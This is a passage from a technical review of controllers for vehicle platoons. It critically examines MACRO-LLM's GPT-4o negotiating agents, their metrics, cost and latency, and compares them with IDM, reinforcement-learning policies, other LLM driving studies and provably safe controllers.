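The agents also pass along the mean and variance of the states of vehicles further away, separately for those ahead and those behind. Each round carries this information one vehicle further, so three rounds reach four vehicles away. Chen and colleagues consider this enough for eight vehicles because each direction is handled separately. That is true for a vehicle in the middle, but the last vehicle, where disturbances that grow along the platoon are largest, receives information only about vehicles 4 to 7 in that step.

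After the vehicles move, each agent compares its reward with its previous reward. If the reward has dropped, the model writes an explanation and revises its plan. Code measures how much the situation has changed since the last step, and the prompt uses this figure to limit how much of the plan the model may rewrite.

In one logged case, vehicle 1 went from accelerating at 1.8 m/s² to braking at 1.3 m/s². The agent for vehicle 2 attributed its lower reward to this change and eased its own braking from 1.05 to 0.82 m/s². Chen and colleagues present this as a sensible correction, which it could be if the gap was too long, but they do not give the gap. They found that 89.3% of such explanations cited other vehicles. The prompt asks the model whether other vehicles caused the drop, so the high share is weak evidence that the explanations are correct.

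### What the code calculates and what the model calculates

Ordinary code calculates the means and variances and measures how much the situation has changed. It also updates the simulated vehicles after each action and checks that the model's answers have the right format.

The language model does the rest, including the predictions and the check against the constraints. Each prediction takes only a line of school physics, which code would compute exactly. Chen and colleagues report that the models sometimes made imprecise estimates, confused the vehicle ahead with the one behind, or attributed one vehicle's proposal to another. In response, the researchers added worked examples, a reminder in every prompt of which vehicle the agent controls, and simple rules, such as that accelerating raises speed and shortens the headway.

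They also prove that proposals never get worse from one negotiation round to the next. The proof assumes that the model ranks proposals correctly, so the guarantee covers only the model's own scores, not the actual gaps between vehicles.

### Scores against other learned controllers

The comparison includes three trained policies. DPPO here is the decentralized version, DMPO adds a learned model of the traffic, and IC3Net learns when vehicles should communicate. The other three methods also use GPT-4o and share the same supporting code, but their agents cooperate in different ways. In ToM-Belief, agents keep track of what the others believe. In ChatEval, all agents write at once and a summarizer condenses their messages. LAMEN agents write private notes as well as public messages. Lower scores are better. Headway errors are in metres and speed errors are in metres per second.

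| Method | Catch-up RMSE-H | Catch-up RMSE-V | Catch-up SD-H | Slow-down RMSE-H | Slow-down RMSE-V | Slow-down SD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACRO-LLM (GPT-4o) | 1.237 | 0.721 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 3.310 | 0.128 |
| DPPO | 1.603 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 1.720 | 3.121 | 1.410 |
| DMPO | 4.765 | 0.534 | 3.025 | 2.226 | 3.059 | 1.742 |
| IC3Net | 8.687 | 4.205 | 7.232 | 7.877 | 4.678 | 5.207 |
| LAMEN | 1.891 | 0.648 | 3.320 | 0.923 | 3.385 | 0.635 |
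| ToM-Belief | 5.514 | 4.409 | 4.002 | 0.641 | 4.681 | 0.225 |
| ChatEval | 5.495 | 2.113 | 2.947 | 3.062 | 5.708 | 0.778 |

MACRO-LLM has the lowest headway errors in both tests. In Catch-up its RMSE-H is 23% below DPPO's and its SD-H 59% below.

DMPO's result suggests that the trained policies could have done better. In *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems*, DMPO learned much faster than DPPO, settling within 100,000 training steps, and its vehicles held a headway of 20 m and a speed of 15 m/s in Catch-up. When Chen and colleagues trained DMPO for 15 million steps, however, its headway error was three times DPPO's. They show that DMPO's reward had stopped improving by the end, but a policy can stop improving at a poor solution.

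Their Catch-up scores also cannot come from the 2020 version of the test, which starts the first vehicle at least 40 m too far back, if RMSE-H includes every vehicle. Even if the first vehicle closes 40 m as quickly as possible, by accelerating at 2.5 m/s² for 4 s and then braking for 4 s, its error alone gives an RMSE-H of about 3.2 m over eight vehicles and 60 s. MACRO-LLM, DPPO and LAMEN all score below 2 m. Either Chen and colleagues used a smaller starting gap, which they do not state, or their score leaves out the first vehicle's headway. The methods in the table presumably all faced the same test and can be compared with each other, but not with the 2020 controllers.

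### Small headway error, large speed error

In Slow-down, MACRO-LLM's speed error is 3.3 m/s, slightly worse than the 3.1 m/s of DPPO and DMPO, although its headways are much closer to the target. This is possible because a whole platoon can drive faster than a reference speed without any gap changing.

Most of the speed error probably comes from the leader's planned slowing, which counts as error if the reference is a fixed 15 m/s. With that reference, a platoon that starts at 22.5 m/s and follows the falling target exactly has a speed error of 3.06 m/s. DMPO scored 3.059 and DPPO 3.121, both within 2% of this figure, which would be a strange coincidence if the reference were different.

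If this explanation is right, the runs started at about 22.5 m/s, because a start at 30 m/s would give an error of 6.1 m/s. That is the easy end of Chu and colleagues' 22.5 to 37.5 m/s range, and the target speed fell by only 0.25 m/s per second. The score would also be a poor measure of control, because a platoon could lower it by braking earlier than the target requires.

Chen and colleagues' description does not settle the matter, and it does not give the starting speed.

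### Against the classical formulas

Chen and colleagues also tuned four classical controllers for Catch-up. They give no classical scores for Slow-down.

| Controller | RMSE-H | SD-H | RMSE-V | SD-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACRO-LLM (GPT-4o) | 1.237 | 0.409 | 0.721 | 0.203 |
| IDM | 1.305 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.166 |
| CACC | 1.446 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.358 |
| PID | 1.467 | 0.726 | 0.508 | 0.153 |
| PD | 1.894 | 1.084 | 1.149 | 0.562 |

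MACRO-LLM's headway error (RMSE-H) is 0.068 m smaller than IDM's, but its speed error is 0.22 m/s larger. The standard deviation of its RMSE-H over five runs was also 0.068 m, so if the runs follow a normal distribution, about one in six would have a larger headway error than IDM's average. IDM is a single formula that any small processor can evaluate in microseconds.

GPT-4o is also the only model with which MACRO-LLM beat IDM on any measure. With Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3.1, it lost on all four.

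### How much depends on the model and the prompts

The same prompts gave very different results with different models.

| Model | Catch-up RMSE-H | Catch-up SD-H | Slow-down RMSE-H | Slow-down SD-H | Cost per vehicle, one Catch-up run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.237 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 0.128 | $17.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.412 | 0.645 | 1.163 | 0.889 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.528 | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.274 | $3.62 |
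| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 1.891 | 0.997 | 1.842 | 1.157 | Not given |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.906 | 1.858 | 2.352 | 1.598 | $1.06 |
| Qwen3-flash | 3.521 | 2.935 | 3.871 | 2.946 | $0.44 |

In the platoon task, the two cheapest models had more than twice GPT-4o's headway error and did worse than even the PD controller. Chen and colleagues call the cheap models competitive and conclude that coordination does not depend on the most expensive one, but their scores support this only for their other task, in which agents choose restrictions to contain an epidemic. The results probably differ because a platoon needs accurate numbers, while the epidemic task offers only a few discrete choices. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

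The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time. Without the step that proposes and checks accelerations, RMSE-H in Catch-up was 8.9 times higher, or about 11 m. Without negotiation it was 5.9 times higher, or about 7.3 m, and without the revision step it was about 2.3 m. GPT-4o therefore needs several rounds of messages in every half-second step to keep a platoon together, because checking its own proposals is not enough.

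Code-calculated averages summarizing the distant vehicles mattered more than extra information. With GPT-4o, leaving out this summary raised RMSE-H from 1.237 to 3.894 m. When every agent instead had the full state of all vehicles but no summary, the error was still 3.147 m. Adding the summary back reduced it to 1.183 m. The model apparently uses a few precalculated numbers better than a long list of raw ones.

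### Time and cost

One remote call to GPT-4o took 5.99 s, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 90 m. Each vehicle made about 837 calls in a 60 s run, or seven per control step. If a vehicle's calls run one after another, each step takes about 42 s to control 0.5 s of driving. The simulation has to pause while the models run, so the scores describe a platoon whose controllers respond instantly.

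One minute of driving cost $17.18 per vehicle, or about $137 for the platoon. At that rate, an hour would cost about $1,000 per vehicle.

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the network and expect smaller models running locally to cut the time per call by a factor of ten. A step would then take about 4 s, which is still eight times too slow. The network is probably not the main cause, because each vehicle's model generated about 5,900 tokens (word fragments) per step, or about 850 per call, which takes seconds on most hardware. To generate that many tokens in time, each vehicle's model would have to produce almost 12,000 per second. The models small enough to run in a car also scored worst.

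### Calling the model less often

In the two-layer version, the agents negotiate only every third, fifth or tenth step. Between negotiations, a simple controller carries out the latest plan and can override it.

| Version | Calls per vehicle | Cost per vehicle | RMSE-H | RMSE-V | SD-H | SD-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 837 | $17.18 | 1.237 | 0.721 | 0.409 | 0.203 |
| Every 3rd step | 280 | $5.05 | 1.408 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.234 |
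| Every 5th step | 167 | $3.05 | 1.319 | 0.721 | 0.524 | 0.281 |
| Every 10th step | 83 | $1.48 | 1.443 | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.225 |

With a tenth of the calls, the system still beat DPPO and LAMEN on all four measures. But tuned IDM beat all three reduced versions, the ones meant for real use, on all four. These versions are also still too slow. A vehicle that plans every tenth step makes about seven calls per plan, which takes 41 s with remote GPT-4o, and the plan covers only the next 5 s.

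It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the result. The paper describes PID as an example of the safety controller, but the experiment used a "simple task-specific feasibility rule", and the paper does not report how often this rule intervened. If it intervened often, the scores partly measure the rule. PID alone scored 1.467 m on RMSE-H, close to the 1.443 m of the cheapest version.

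### How close the vehicles came

Chen and colleagues do not report the smallest gap or the number of collisions. They write that the reduced versions stayed within the benchmark's "validity constraints" and take this as proof that the override protects the vehicles. In the 2020 benchmark, the headway constraint is a minimum of 1 m, so a run could satisfy it and still come very close to a crash. They report variation between runs only for the four averages, such as an SD-H of 0.128 m with a standard deviation of 0.054 m in Slow-down.

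The averages limit how bad a single event could have been, because a vehicle that accelerates and brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² needs time to close a gap and reopen it, and the squared error adds up during that time. In a Slow-down run with MACRO-LLM's average RMSE-H of 0.496 m, no gap can have fallen below about 12 m, even if one vehicle caused all of the error. So the platoon was safe in that test, although the test was probably easy. In Catch-up, the same calculation with an RMSE-H of 1.237 m allows a gap as short as about 4 m, which is a time headway of 0.27 s at 15 m/s. Both limits assume that the score covers all eight vehicles and follows the published formula.

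### Letting a formula do the driving

Other researchers give the language model less to do and let a formula control the car. *CoMAL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2024) simulates traffic in which automated cars drive among human ones. The automated cars' agents take turns posting messages and agree on roles such as leader and follower. Each agent then sets the desired speed, minimum spacing and maximum acceleration in IDM, the formula that drives its car. The time gap stays fixed, so a poor choice by the model can make the car slow or jerky, but IDM still reacts to the car ahead.

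On a ring road with 22 cars, one of them automated, the language-model controller cut the standard deviation of speed from 0.79 to 0.29 m/s at almost the same average speed. Where a side road merges into a highway and a third of the cars were automated, the average speed was 7.42 m/s, compared with 6.40 m/s with only human drivers and 11.5 to 17.4 m/s with reinforcement learning. On a figure-eight track where all 14 cars were automated, GPT-4o mini reached 6.29 m/s, faster than the best trained policy at 5.96 m/s. The smallest model, Qwen-7B, reached only 4.80 m/s, slower than ordinary IDM drivers at 5.61 m/s. Yao and colleagues measured only speeds, so their results do not show how close the cars came to each other.

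*ConvoyLLM* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts crashes in simulations of eight cars that drive in formation across three lanes of a highway. For each car, the model LLaMA-3.3 chooses one of five actions: continue, change lane to the left or right, accelerate, or slow down. It is given three examples from similar past situations, which all the cars share. A formula then turns the choice into motion and holds the formation, with a target of 10 m between cars in the same lane at 25 m/s. If that distance runs from front bumper to front bumper and the cars are 5 m long, the time headway is only 0.2 s.

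Lu and colleagues ran 50 tests at each traffic density. They counted a test as a success if all eight cars completed 1,000 m, about 40 s of driving, without a collision.

| Other vehicles on the road | Successful runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 of 50 | 76% |
| 30 | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| 40 | 32 of 50 | 64% |

With so few runs, the drop from 76% to 64% could be chance, but the overall success rate is poor. At least one car crashed or did not finish in 44 of 150 drives, each lasting less than a minute. Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method balances safety and efficiency, partly because the average speed stayed near 25 m/s. They did not test another controller in the same traffic, so the failures could come from the model's choices, the short target distance or the formula.

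### Same average gap, nine times the crashes

A good average also hid danger in a study of merging. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested language models as stand-ins for human drivers in simulations, not as platoon controllers. Two cars approach a point where their lanes join, neither has right of way, and the drivers control only acceleration. A separate copy of the same model drives each car. Once a second, each copy receives the speeds and distances as text and returns a plan for the next 4 s, and the simulator carries out the first second of that plan.

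The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 110 runs each and compared them with people who had done the same driving task in a simulator.

| Driver | Runs with a collision | Average gap at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.83% | 3.85 m |
| o3 | 0% | 9.28 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.45% | 3.84 m |

Gemini crashed nine times as often as people did, even though its average gap was within 1 cm of theirs. The average excludes runs that ended in a collision, so the crashes could not lower it. o3 avoided every crash by keeping a gap more than twice as long as people do, which would reduce capacity on a road.

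Both models responded to distance much as people did, but not to relative speed. At a given projected headway, people were less likely to go first when their car was faster than the other. Gemini was more likely to go first when its car was faster, and o3 showed no clear effect of relative speed. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor format for reasoning about distance and speed together. Poor handling of relative speed would be a serious weakness in a platoon, where the relative-speed term damps a follower's response, though following a car in one lane is simpler than negotiating a merge.

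The prompt also affected collision rates, and its effect differed between the models. Deleting the instruction to drive like a human lowered Gemini's collision rate from 25% to 15% but raised o3's from 0% to 1.8%. Deleting the record of recent movements raised Gemini's rate to 38% and o3's to 2.7%. A prompt that works safely with one model therefore needs new crash tests before use with another.

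## What happens as platoons get longer

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests of MACRO-LLM with eight vehicles. In the Catch-up test, they also tried platoons of 16, 24 and 32, using GPT-4o for every agent. The headway error, RMSE-H, fell each time they added vehicles.

| Vehicles | RMSE-H | RMSE-V | SD-H | SD-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.237 m | 0.721 m/s | 0.409 m | 0.203 m/s |
| 16 | 1.003 m | 0.749 m/s | 0.493 m | 0.355 m/s |
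| 24 | 0.908 m | 0.664 m/s | 0.520 m | 0.382 m/s |
| 32 | 0.728 m | 0.628 m/s | 0.433 m | 0.397 m/s |

The two SD scores, which measure how much the vehicles differ from one another, did not improve. SD-H peaked at 24 vehicles and ended slightly above its starting value, while SD-V nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues describe all four measures as stable. They say RMSE-H fell because a growing share of the vehicles had already settled, which diluted the deviations of those still responding, and SD-H rose because a large platoon takes longer to synchronize.

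### How a longer platoon dilutes the error

Let E be the sum of all the vehicles' mean squared headway errors. The pooled score for N vehicles is then

RMSE-H = √(E / N)

Suppose a disturbance affects only the first few vehicles and the rest keep a headway of exactly 20 m. Adding undisturbed vehicles at the back increases the vehicle count N but not the total squared headway error E, so RMSE-H falls as 1/√N. Going from 8 to 32 vehicles halves it, from 1.237 to 0.62 m, although no vehicle drives better.

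Multiplying the squared score by N undoes the averaging and recovers E.

| Vehicles | RMSE-H, measured | RMSE-H if only dilution acted | Total error E = N × RMSE-H² | Smallest gap the score allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.237 m | 1.237 m | 12.2 m² | 3.7 m |
| 16 | 1.003 m | 0.87 m | 16.1 m² | 1.8 m |
| 24 | 0.908 m | 0.71 m | 19.8 m² | 0.3 m |
| 32 | 0.728 m | 0.62 m | 17.0 m² | 1.4 m |

Compared with 8 vehicles, the total error was 62% higher at 24 and 39% higher at 32, while the published score improved throughout. The score therefore improved because the error was spread over more vehicles, but the added vehicles also contributed error. If the first eight vehicles drove as before, vehicles 9 to 24 each had an RMSE of about 0.7 m.

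The drop in total error between 24 and 32 vehicles is odd, as eight extra vehicles at the back can only add to the sum unless the vehicles in front of them also drive differently. That is possible because MACRO-LLM's agents negotiate with the vehicles behind them. But part of the drop may be chance, since the spread of RMSE-H between runs at eight vehicles corresponds to about 1.4 m² of total error.

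The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which one vehicle caused all the error. The actual gaps were probably much longer. Still, the eight-vehicle score rules out a collision, which the 2020 benchmark defines as a headway under 1 m, while the better score at 24 vehicles does not.

Dilution should also have lowered the SD scores. If the same number of vehicles deviates at any moment, the spread across the platoon falls roughly as 1/√N, so at 32 vehicles SD-H should have dropped to about 0.2 m and SD-V to about 0.1 m/s. The measured SD-H is twice as high and the measured SD-V almost four times as high, so in the longer platoons more vehicles were off target at once, or they were further off.

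Chen and colleagues also point out that MACRO-LLM's SD-H at 32 vehicles is 56.4% below that of DPPO, the trained policy, but the DPPO figure comes from a platoon of eight. They ran no other controller in the longer platoons, not even the tuned IDM that nearly matched MACRO-LLM at eight vehicles.

### A 60 s run can end too early

All these runs lasted 60 s, and Chen and colleagues report that every vehicle settled within 40 s at every platoon size. However, a vehicle that the disturbance has not yet reached also looks settled and adds almost nothing to the error.

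Disturbances can spread slowly through a platoon. Under the simple follower law with gains k_p = 0.2 and k_v = 0.5 and a constant target distance, the part of a disturbance that grows most takes about 3.1 s to pass from one vehicle to the next. This delay is the rate at which the phase lag of G increases with frequency, taken at the most amplified frequency. The disturbance would reach the 8th vehicle after 21 s, the 20th after 58 s and the 32nd after 95 s, more than half a minute after the test ended. With a time gap of 1 s, the delay is 1.9 s per vehicle, and the disturbance would reach the 32nd vehicle just as the test ended.

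MACRO-LLM may pass disturbances on faster because its agents exchange messages before they act. The rising SD-V also suggests that the disturbance traveled far down the platoon. But a 60 s run gives a 32-vehicle platoon only a quarter as much time per vehicle as an 8-vehicle one, and the last 20 s of calm cover only one or two cycles of the slow waves that tend to grow. A fair test of platoon length would use longer runs for longer platoons.

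### Measures that do not dilute

The example in which one vehicle follows at 1 m for 2 s while all the others hold 20 m shows which measures remain useful when platoon length changes.

| Measure, 60 s run | 8 vehicles | 32 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE-H | 1.23 m | 0.61 m |
| SD-H | 0.21 m | 0.11 m |
| Total squared error, N × T × RMSE-H² | 722 m²·s | 722 m²·s |
| RMSE of the worst vehicle | 3.47 m | 3.47 m |
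| Minimum gap | 1 m | 1 m |

Total squared error is the easiest to recover, because a reader can calculate it from a published RMSE-H, the number of vehicles and the length of the run in seconds (T). If a disturbance dies out, the total levels off as the platoon grows. If every vehicle passes the disturbance on unchanged, the total rises in proportion to the number of vehicles and RMSE-H stays flat. If the disturbance grows, the total rises faster than that, and eventually RMSE-H rises too. MACRO-LLM's totals for up to 24 vehicles look like a large error at the front plus a smaller, steady one for each added vehicle, without steep growth.

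The total doesn't show where in the platoon the error is, though. To find out, a researcher can list each vehicle's error in order, as Abdelrahman and colleagues did for each gap, and divide each error by that of the vehicle ahead. The tail vehicle's error alone is a quick substitute if the run is long enough for the disturbance to reach the tail.

The worst vehicle's error and the minimum gap are the measures most relevant to safety, but they tend to get worse as a platoon gets longer, even if each vehicle drives equally well, because there are more chances for something to go wrong. If each vehicle independently has a 1% chance of a crash in a run, a platoon of 8 has at least one crash in 7.7% of runs and a platoon of 32 in 27.5%. Crash counts from different platoon sizes are therefore comparable only if researchers also report them per vehicle.

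### Trucks that collide only in a longer platoon

A controller that causes only discomfort in a platoon of two vehicles can cause a crash in a platoon of eight. In *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*, Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) simulated trucks using three controllers, none of them learned. The target gap was 5 m plus the distance travelled in 1 s, and the actuator lag was 0.4 s. In each 300 s run, the leader sped up from 18 to 25 m/s.

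The first controller reacts only to the spacing error and uses no radio data. The second matches the speed of the truck ahead and ignores spacing. The third, the researchers' own, is a PID controller that uses both spacing and speed. All three have the same safety filter, which overrides commands that would bring the truck too close.

| Controller | Largest spacing error, 2 trucks | Largest spacing error, 8 trucks |
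|---|---|---|
| Spacing only | 5.48 m | 193.58 m |
| Speed matching only | 0.61 m | 0.64 m |
| PID | 0.37 m | 0.37 m |

With the spacing-only controller, the second truck already oscillated in a platoon of two. In the platoon of eight, the trucks collided from the seventh onwards despite the safety filter, which can only choose commands that the truck can physically carry out. The largest error grew 35-fold over six more trucks, an average factor of about 1.8 per truck.

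Hammerl and colleagues also tested emergency braking with four trucks. The spacing-only controller avoided a collision, although its safety margin fell to 0.01 m. With eight trucks, the same controller crashed while the leader was only speeding up, so testing it with just four trucks could have missed this failure.

The researchers describe the failing controller as one without radio communication, but its lack of a relative-speed term probably matters more. Radar can measure relative speed, and IDM, which they also class as a controller without radio, uses it. Without that term, the simple string-stability condition at a time gap of 1 s requires at least 2 m/s² of acceleration per metre of spacing error, five times the spacing gain in their PID controller. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a good radar-only controller would do with eight trucks.

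### How long a platoon of retrofitted cars could be

Massow and colleagues, whose cars keep a constant distance of about 3 m as they pull away, estimated how long such a platoon could be before the growing accelerations became too harsh. They measured by what percentage K the peak commanded acceleration grew from a lead car to one follower, and they assumed the same growth at every further car:

u_n = u₁·(1 + K)ⁿ⁻¹

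Here u₁ is the leader's peak and u_n is the nth car's. They set the limit at 3.3 m/s², close to the highest accelerations ordinary drivers use when pulling away in a city. For a leader accelerating at 2 m/s², this gives the following platoon lengths. The last column applies the same formula to tests behind a different lead car, which had a petrol engine.

| Spacing rule | Growth per car, simulated | Growth per car, measured | Longest platoon | Growth behind the petrol car | Longest platoon at that rate |
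|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant distance, corrected for radio delay | 3.6% | 7.6% | 7 cars | 10% | 6 cars |
| Constant distance, uncorrected | 1.8% | 6.4% | 9 cars | 16% | 4 cars |
| Gap may stretch briefly while accelerating | 0.7% | 5.1% | 11 cars | 12% | 5 cars |
| Time gap of 0.05 s | 0% | 3.1% | 17 cars | 15% | 4 cars |

In the first set of road tests, the controller that held the distance most precisely allowed the shortest platoon. It let the gap widen by no more than 0.1 m, compared with 0.44 m for the controller with a time gap, but needed harsher acceleration to do so. Ranking the controllers by average headway error would have placed it above the one best suited to long platoons.

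With the simulated growth of 0.7% per car, the same formula allows 72 cars, but with the growth measured on the road for that spacing rule, it allows only 11. The lead car mattered as much as the spacing rule. With the petrol car in the lead, the time-gap rule went from the best of the four to nearly the worst, and its limit fell from 17 cars to 4. Even 4 is too high, because the petrol car's commanded acceleration briefly exceeded 3 m/s².

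These limits are rough, as Massow and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured only one follower. Its overshoot partly reflects the difference between two particular drivetrains, so the next car could amplify more or less. Their simulation of 30 cars doesn't show how much this would vary, because it used identical cars and real cars differ.

One system can enforce any platoon length limit an engineer chooses without a central coordinator. Each car transmits the number of cars ahead of it in the platoon, and the next car adds one to get its own count. A car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a normal time gap, which splits the platoon.

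### Bounds that hold at any length

A stronger solution is a controller whose errors stay within limits that do not depend on the number of vehicles. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) presents one that was designed mathematically, without training. Each follower measures only its own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the relative speed. Its minimum distance includes extra room to brake when it is faster than the vehicle ahead. When the engine cannot deliver the requested force, the controller temporarily allows a longer gap.

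The researchers prove that the vehicles never collide, even though their masses, engines and brakes differ, and that every spacing error stays within a bound that does not depend on platoon length. They also prove that each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds the vehicle ahead has had so far, widened by a fixed allowance Θ.

The bound on how far a vehicle's speed can differ from the leader's does grow with length. If all the vehicles start within the leader's range of speeds, the ith follower satisfies

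|vᵢ − v₀| ≤ (leader's highest speed − leader's lowest speed) + i·Θ

For the 100th follower, the last term is 100·Θ. A separate upper limit on each vehicle's speed keeps this sum from growing without end.

The accumulation did not appear in simulation when Trakas and colleagues ran platoons of 2 to 100 followers in stop-and-go traffic for 1,000 s. Among the larger platoons, the greatest deviation from the leader's speed hardly changed with length, and the vehicles at the rear responded later. The run was almost 17 times as long as in the MACRO-LLM tests, which gave the disturbance far more time to reach the rear.

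The proof comes at a price in road space. Its conditions imply a time gap longer than

2·v_max / a

where v_max is the highest speed the controller allows and a is the acceleration that every vehicle is certain to achieve at full power. For v_max = 30 m/s and a generous a = 4.9 m/s², the time gap must exceed 12 s, or about 370 m at top speed. No platoon would save fuel or road space at that distance. Trakas and colleagues call the condition conservative and found that much shorter gaps also worked in their simulations, but the proof does not cover those gaps. "No collision" can also mean very little distance: in an emergency-braking test with 20 followers, the smallest gap was about 0.3 m.

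### Why a trained policy cannot simply be lengthened

Engineers can copy a formula such as IDM into each car they add to a platoon. But many multi-agent methods train a separate network for each position, so a platoon trained with eight vehicles has no policy for a ninth. Copying the eighth vehicle's network into the ninth does not solve the problem, because the eighth vehicle was trained with nothing behind it and would now have a follower.

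The same problem arises when a vehicle leaves. If vehicle 4 turns off, vehicle 5 ends up behind vehicle 3, and each network has learned to work with a neighbour that drives differently from its new one. Jiang and colleagues warn that such inconsistency can make a platoon less reliable and less safe when it has more vehicles than in training.

Retraining for each length is possible but slow. Chen and colleagues needed 39 hours to train DPPO and 75 hours to train DMPO. At those rates, covering every length from 2 to 32 on one graphics card would take about 50 days with DPPO and 97 days with DMPO, even if longer platoons trained as fast as short ones. A company could run these jobs in parallel on newer hardware, so training time alone does not rule out this approach. A harder problem is that the platoon would have to swap all its networks while driving whenever a vehicle joined or left.

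MACRO-LLM avoids retraining because every agent uses the same language model and prompts. Its cost per vehicle for a 60 s run stayed nearly constant, between $17.18 and $18.33, because each agent receives a summary of distant vehicles instead of a list that grows with the platoon. Total cost still rises, from about $137 for 8 vehicles to $565 for 32. The summaries also cover a smaller share of a long platoon. The constant cost per vehicle suggests that Chen and colleagues kept three negotiation rounds for 32 vehicles. If so, the last vehicle would receive information only about vehicles 28 to 31 in any one step.

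A trained policy can also work at several platoon lengths if all vehicles share it. Abdelrahman and colleagues, for example, trained one network on three vehicles and used it for eight. However, a shared network usually receives only local measurements, because a list of every other vehicle's state would change size with the platoon.

Jiang and colleagues designed communication-aware reinforcement learning (CA-RL) to give a shared policy information about the whole platoon. Each vehicle observes its own speed and acceleration, the gap ahead and the relative speed. Two small neural networks, the same in every vehicle, then compress this information into messages that travel in both directions. In the first pass, vehicle i combines its observation oᵢ with the message from the vehicle behind and sends the result forwards:

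Fᵢ = f_F(oᵢ, Fᵢ₊₁)

In the second pass, it combines Fᵢ with the message from the vehicle ahead and sends the result backwards:

Bᵢ = f_B(Fᵢ, Bᵢ₋₁)

In a platoon of three, the forward message F₁ contains a summary of all three vehicles, and B₁ carries that summary back to vehicle 2, which passes an updated version to vehicle 3. Each message has a fixed size, so a vehicle's inputs stay the same size whether the platoon has 3 or 30 vehicles. The policy only adjusts IDM's acceleration, so a vehicle that joins the platoon starts with sensible behaviour.

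Jiang and colleagues report that CA-RL outperformed their comparison methods in several traffic scenarios and stayed reliable when the number of vehicles changed. This is evidence that a shared policy can handle vehicles being added or removed. It does not settle whether disturbances grow along the platoon, because a shared policy that amplifies them by a few percent will do so at every vehicle.

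Longer platoons also have longer communication delays. The equations use messages from the same time step, but the last vehicle receives its message only after the first pass has reached the front and the second has travelled all the way back, which takes 2(N − 1) transmissions. If each takes 0.05 s, the delay Massow and colleagues assumed for one radio link, all the transmissions together take 0.7 s for 8 vehicles and 3.1 s for 32. At 15 m/s, the last of the 32 vehicles would travel about 46 m before receiving the full message. It could act on older messages in the meantime, but its information about distant vehicles would become more outdated as the platoon grew.

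## Conditions that break trained controllers

Driving conditions can differ from training in platoon length, the lead vehicle's behavior, or the quality of radio messages, which may be late, incomplete or false. Some controllers fail even in familiar conditions because their training reward gave too little weight to safety. Classical controllers share several of these weaknesses, so a crash alone does not show that learning caused it.

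### Lead vehicles outside the training range

Training corrects a network's output only in situations the training data contains. Suppose an expert's demonstrations never include a closing speed above 2 m/s, and the expert brakes at 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of closing speed. Two networks can match these demonstrations exactly and still differ at higher closing speeds. One keeps braking in proportion to closing speed, while the other never brakes harder than 1 m/s². If each starts 30 m behind a slower car and closes at 10 m/s, the first matches the other car's speed with 10 m to spare, and the second hits it at about 6 m/s. Their training errors are identical, so nothing in training favours the first. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it learns only from situations reached in its own trial runs.

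*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that a learned driving model often fails to avoid a stopped vehicle. The model turns images and text into driving actions and is not a platoon controller. When the researchers inserted a stationary vehicle into 24 simulated scenes, front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had previously driven cleanly. Because an inserted vehicle might look artificial, they also stopped a vehicle that was already in the scene, and the model again failed to avoid it. They attribute this to a weak link between what the model perceives and what it does, so more training data might not be enough to fix it.

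Controllers do not always crash outside their training range. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) studied two car-following networks trained behind lead vehicles driving at 17 to 30 m/s. Neither network crashed in 10 hours of simulated driving with lead speeds of up to 40 m/s and braking of up to 6 m/s². *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a planner that trained on a narrow range of city driving but coped with very different conditions. Most of its collisions came from aggressive driving by other vehicles. The paper suggests adding near misses to the training data, with examples of early, defensive braking, so that the network learns how to respond. Hart and colleagues' randomly generated lead vehicles serve a similar purpose.

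With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest in the 10-hour test, a car can brake at no more than about 3.9 m/s², whatever its controller commands. Neither of the two car-following networks can observe how slippery the road is, and IDM has no term for it.

### A lead vehicle trained to provoke crashes

Ordinary tests rarely reach the situations that a network handles worst, so Kuutti and colleagues trained another network to find them. It drove the lead vehicle, and its reward was 1 divided by the follower's time headway, up to a cap of 100. One of the two followers had learned by imitating an expert driver, and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had a target time headway of 2 s.

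The lead vehicle could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 6 m/s², and its speed had to stay within a set range. The researchers chose these limits to keep every crash avoidable, and simple arithmetic supports the choice. Suppose both cars drive at 35 m/s, 70 m apart, on the most slippery road, and the lead vehicle slows to 12 m/s at 6 m/s². A follower that can brake at only 3.9 m/s² loses about 24 m of its gap. If it also reacts a full second late, it loses another 23 m, which leaves more than 20 m.

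For each speed range and follower, the researchers trained the lead vehicle five times, for 2,500 simulated drives of up to five minutes each. The table gives the average number of crashes per 2,500 drives.

| Lead vehicle's speed | Imitation-learned follower | Reinforcement-learned follower |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s (training range) | 486.6 (19%) | 0 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 799.6 (32%) | 0 |
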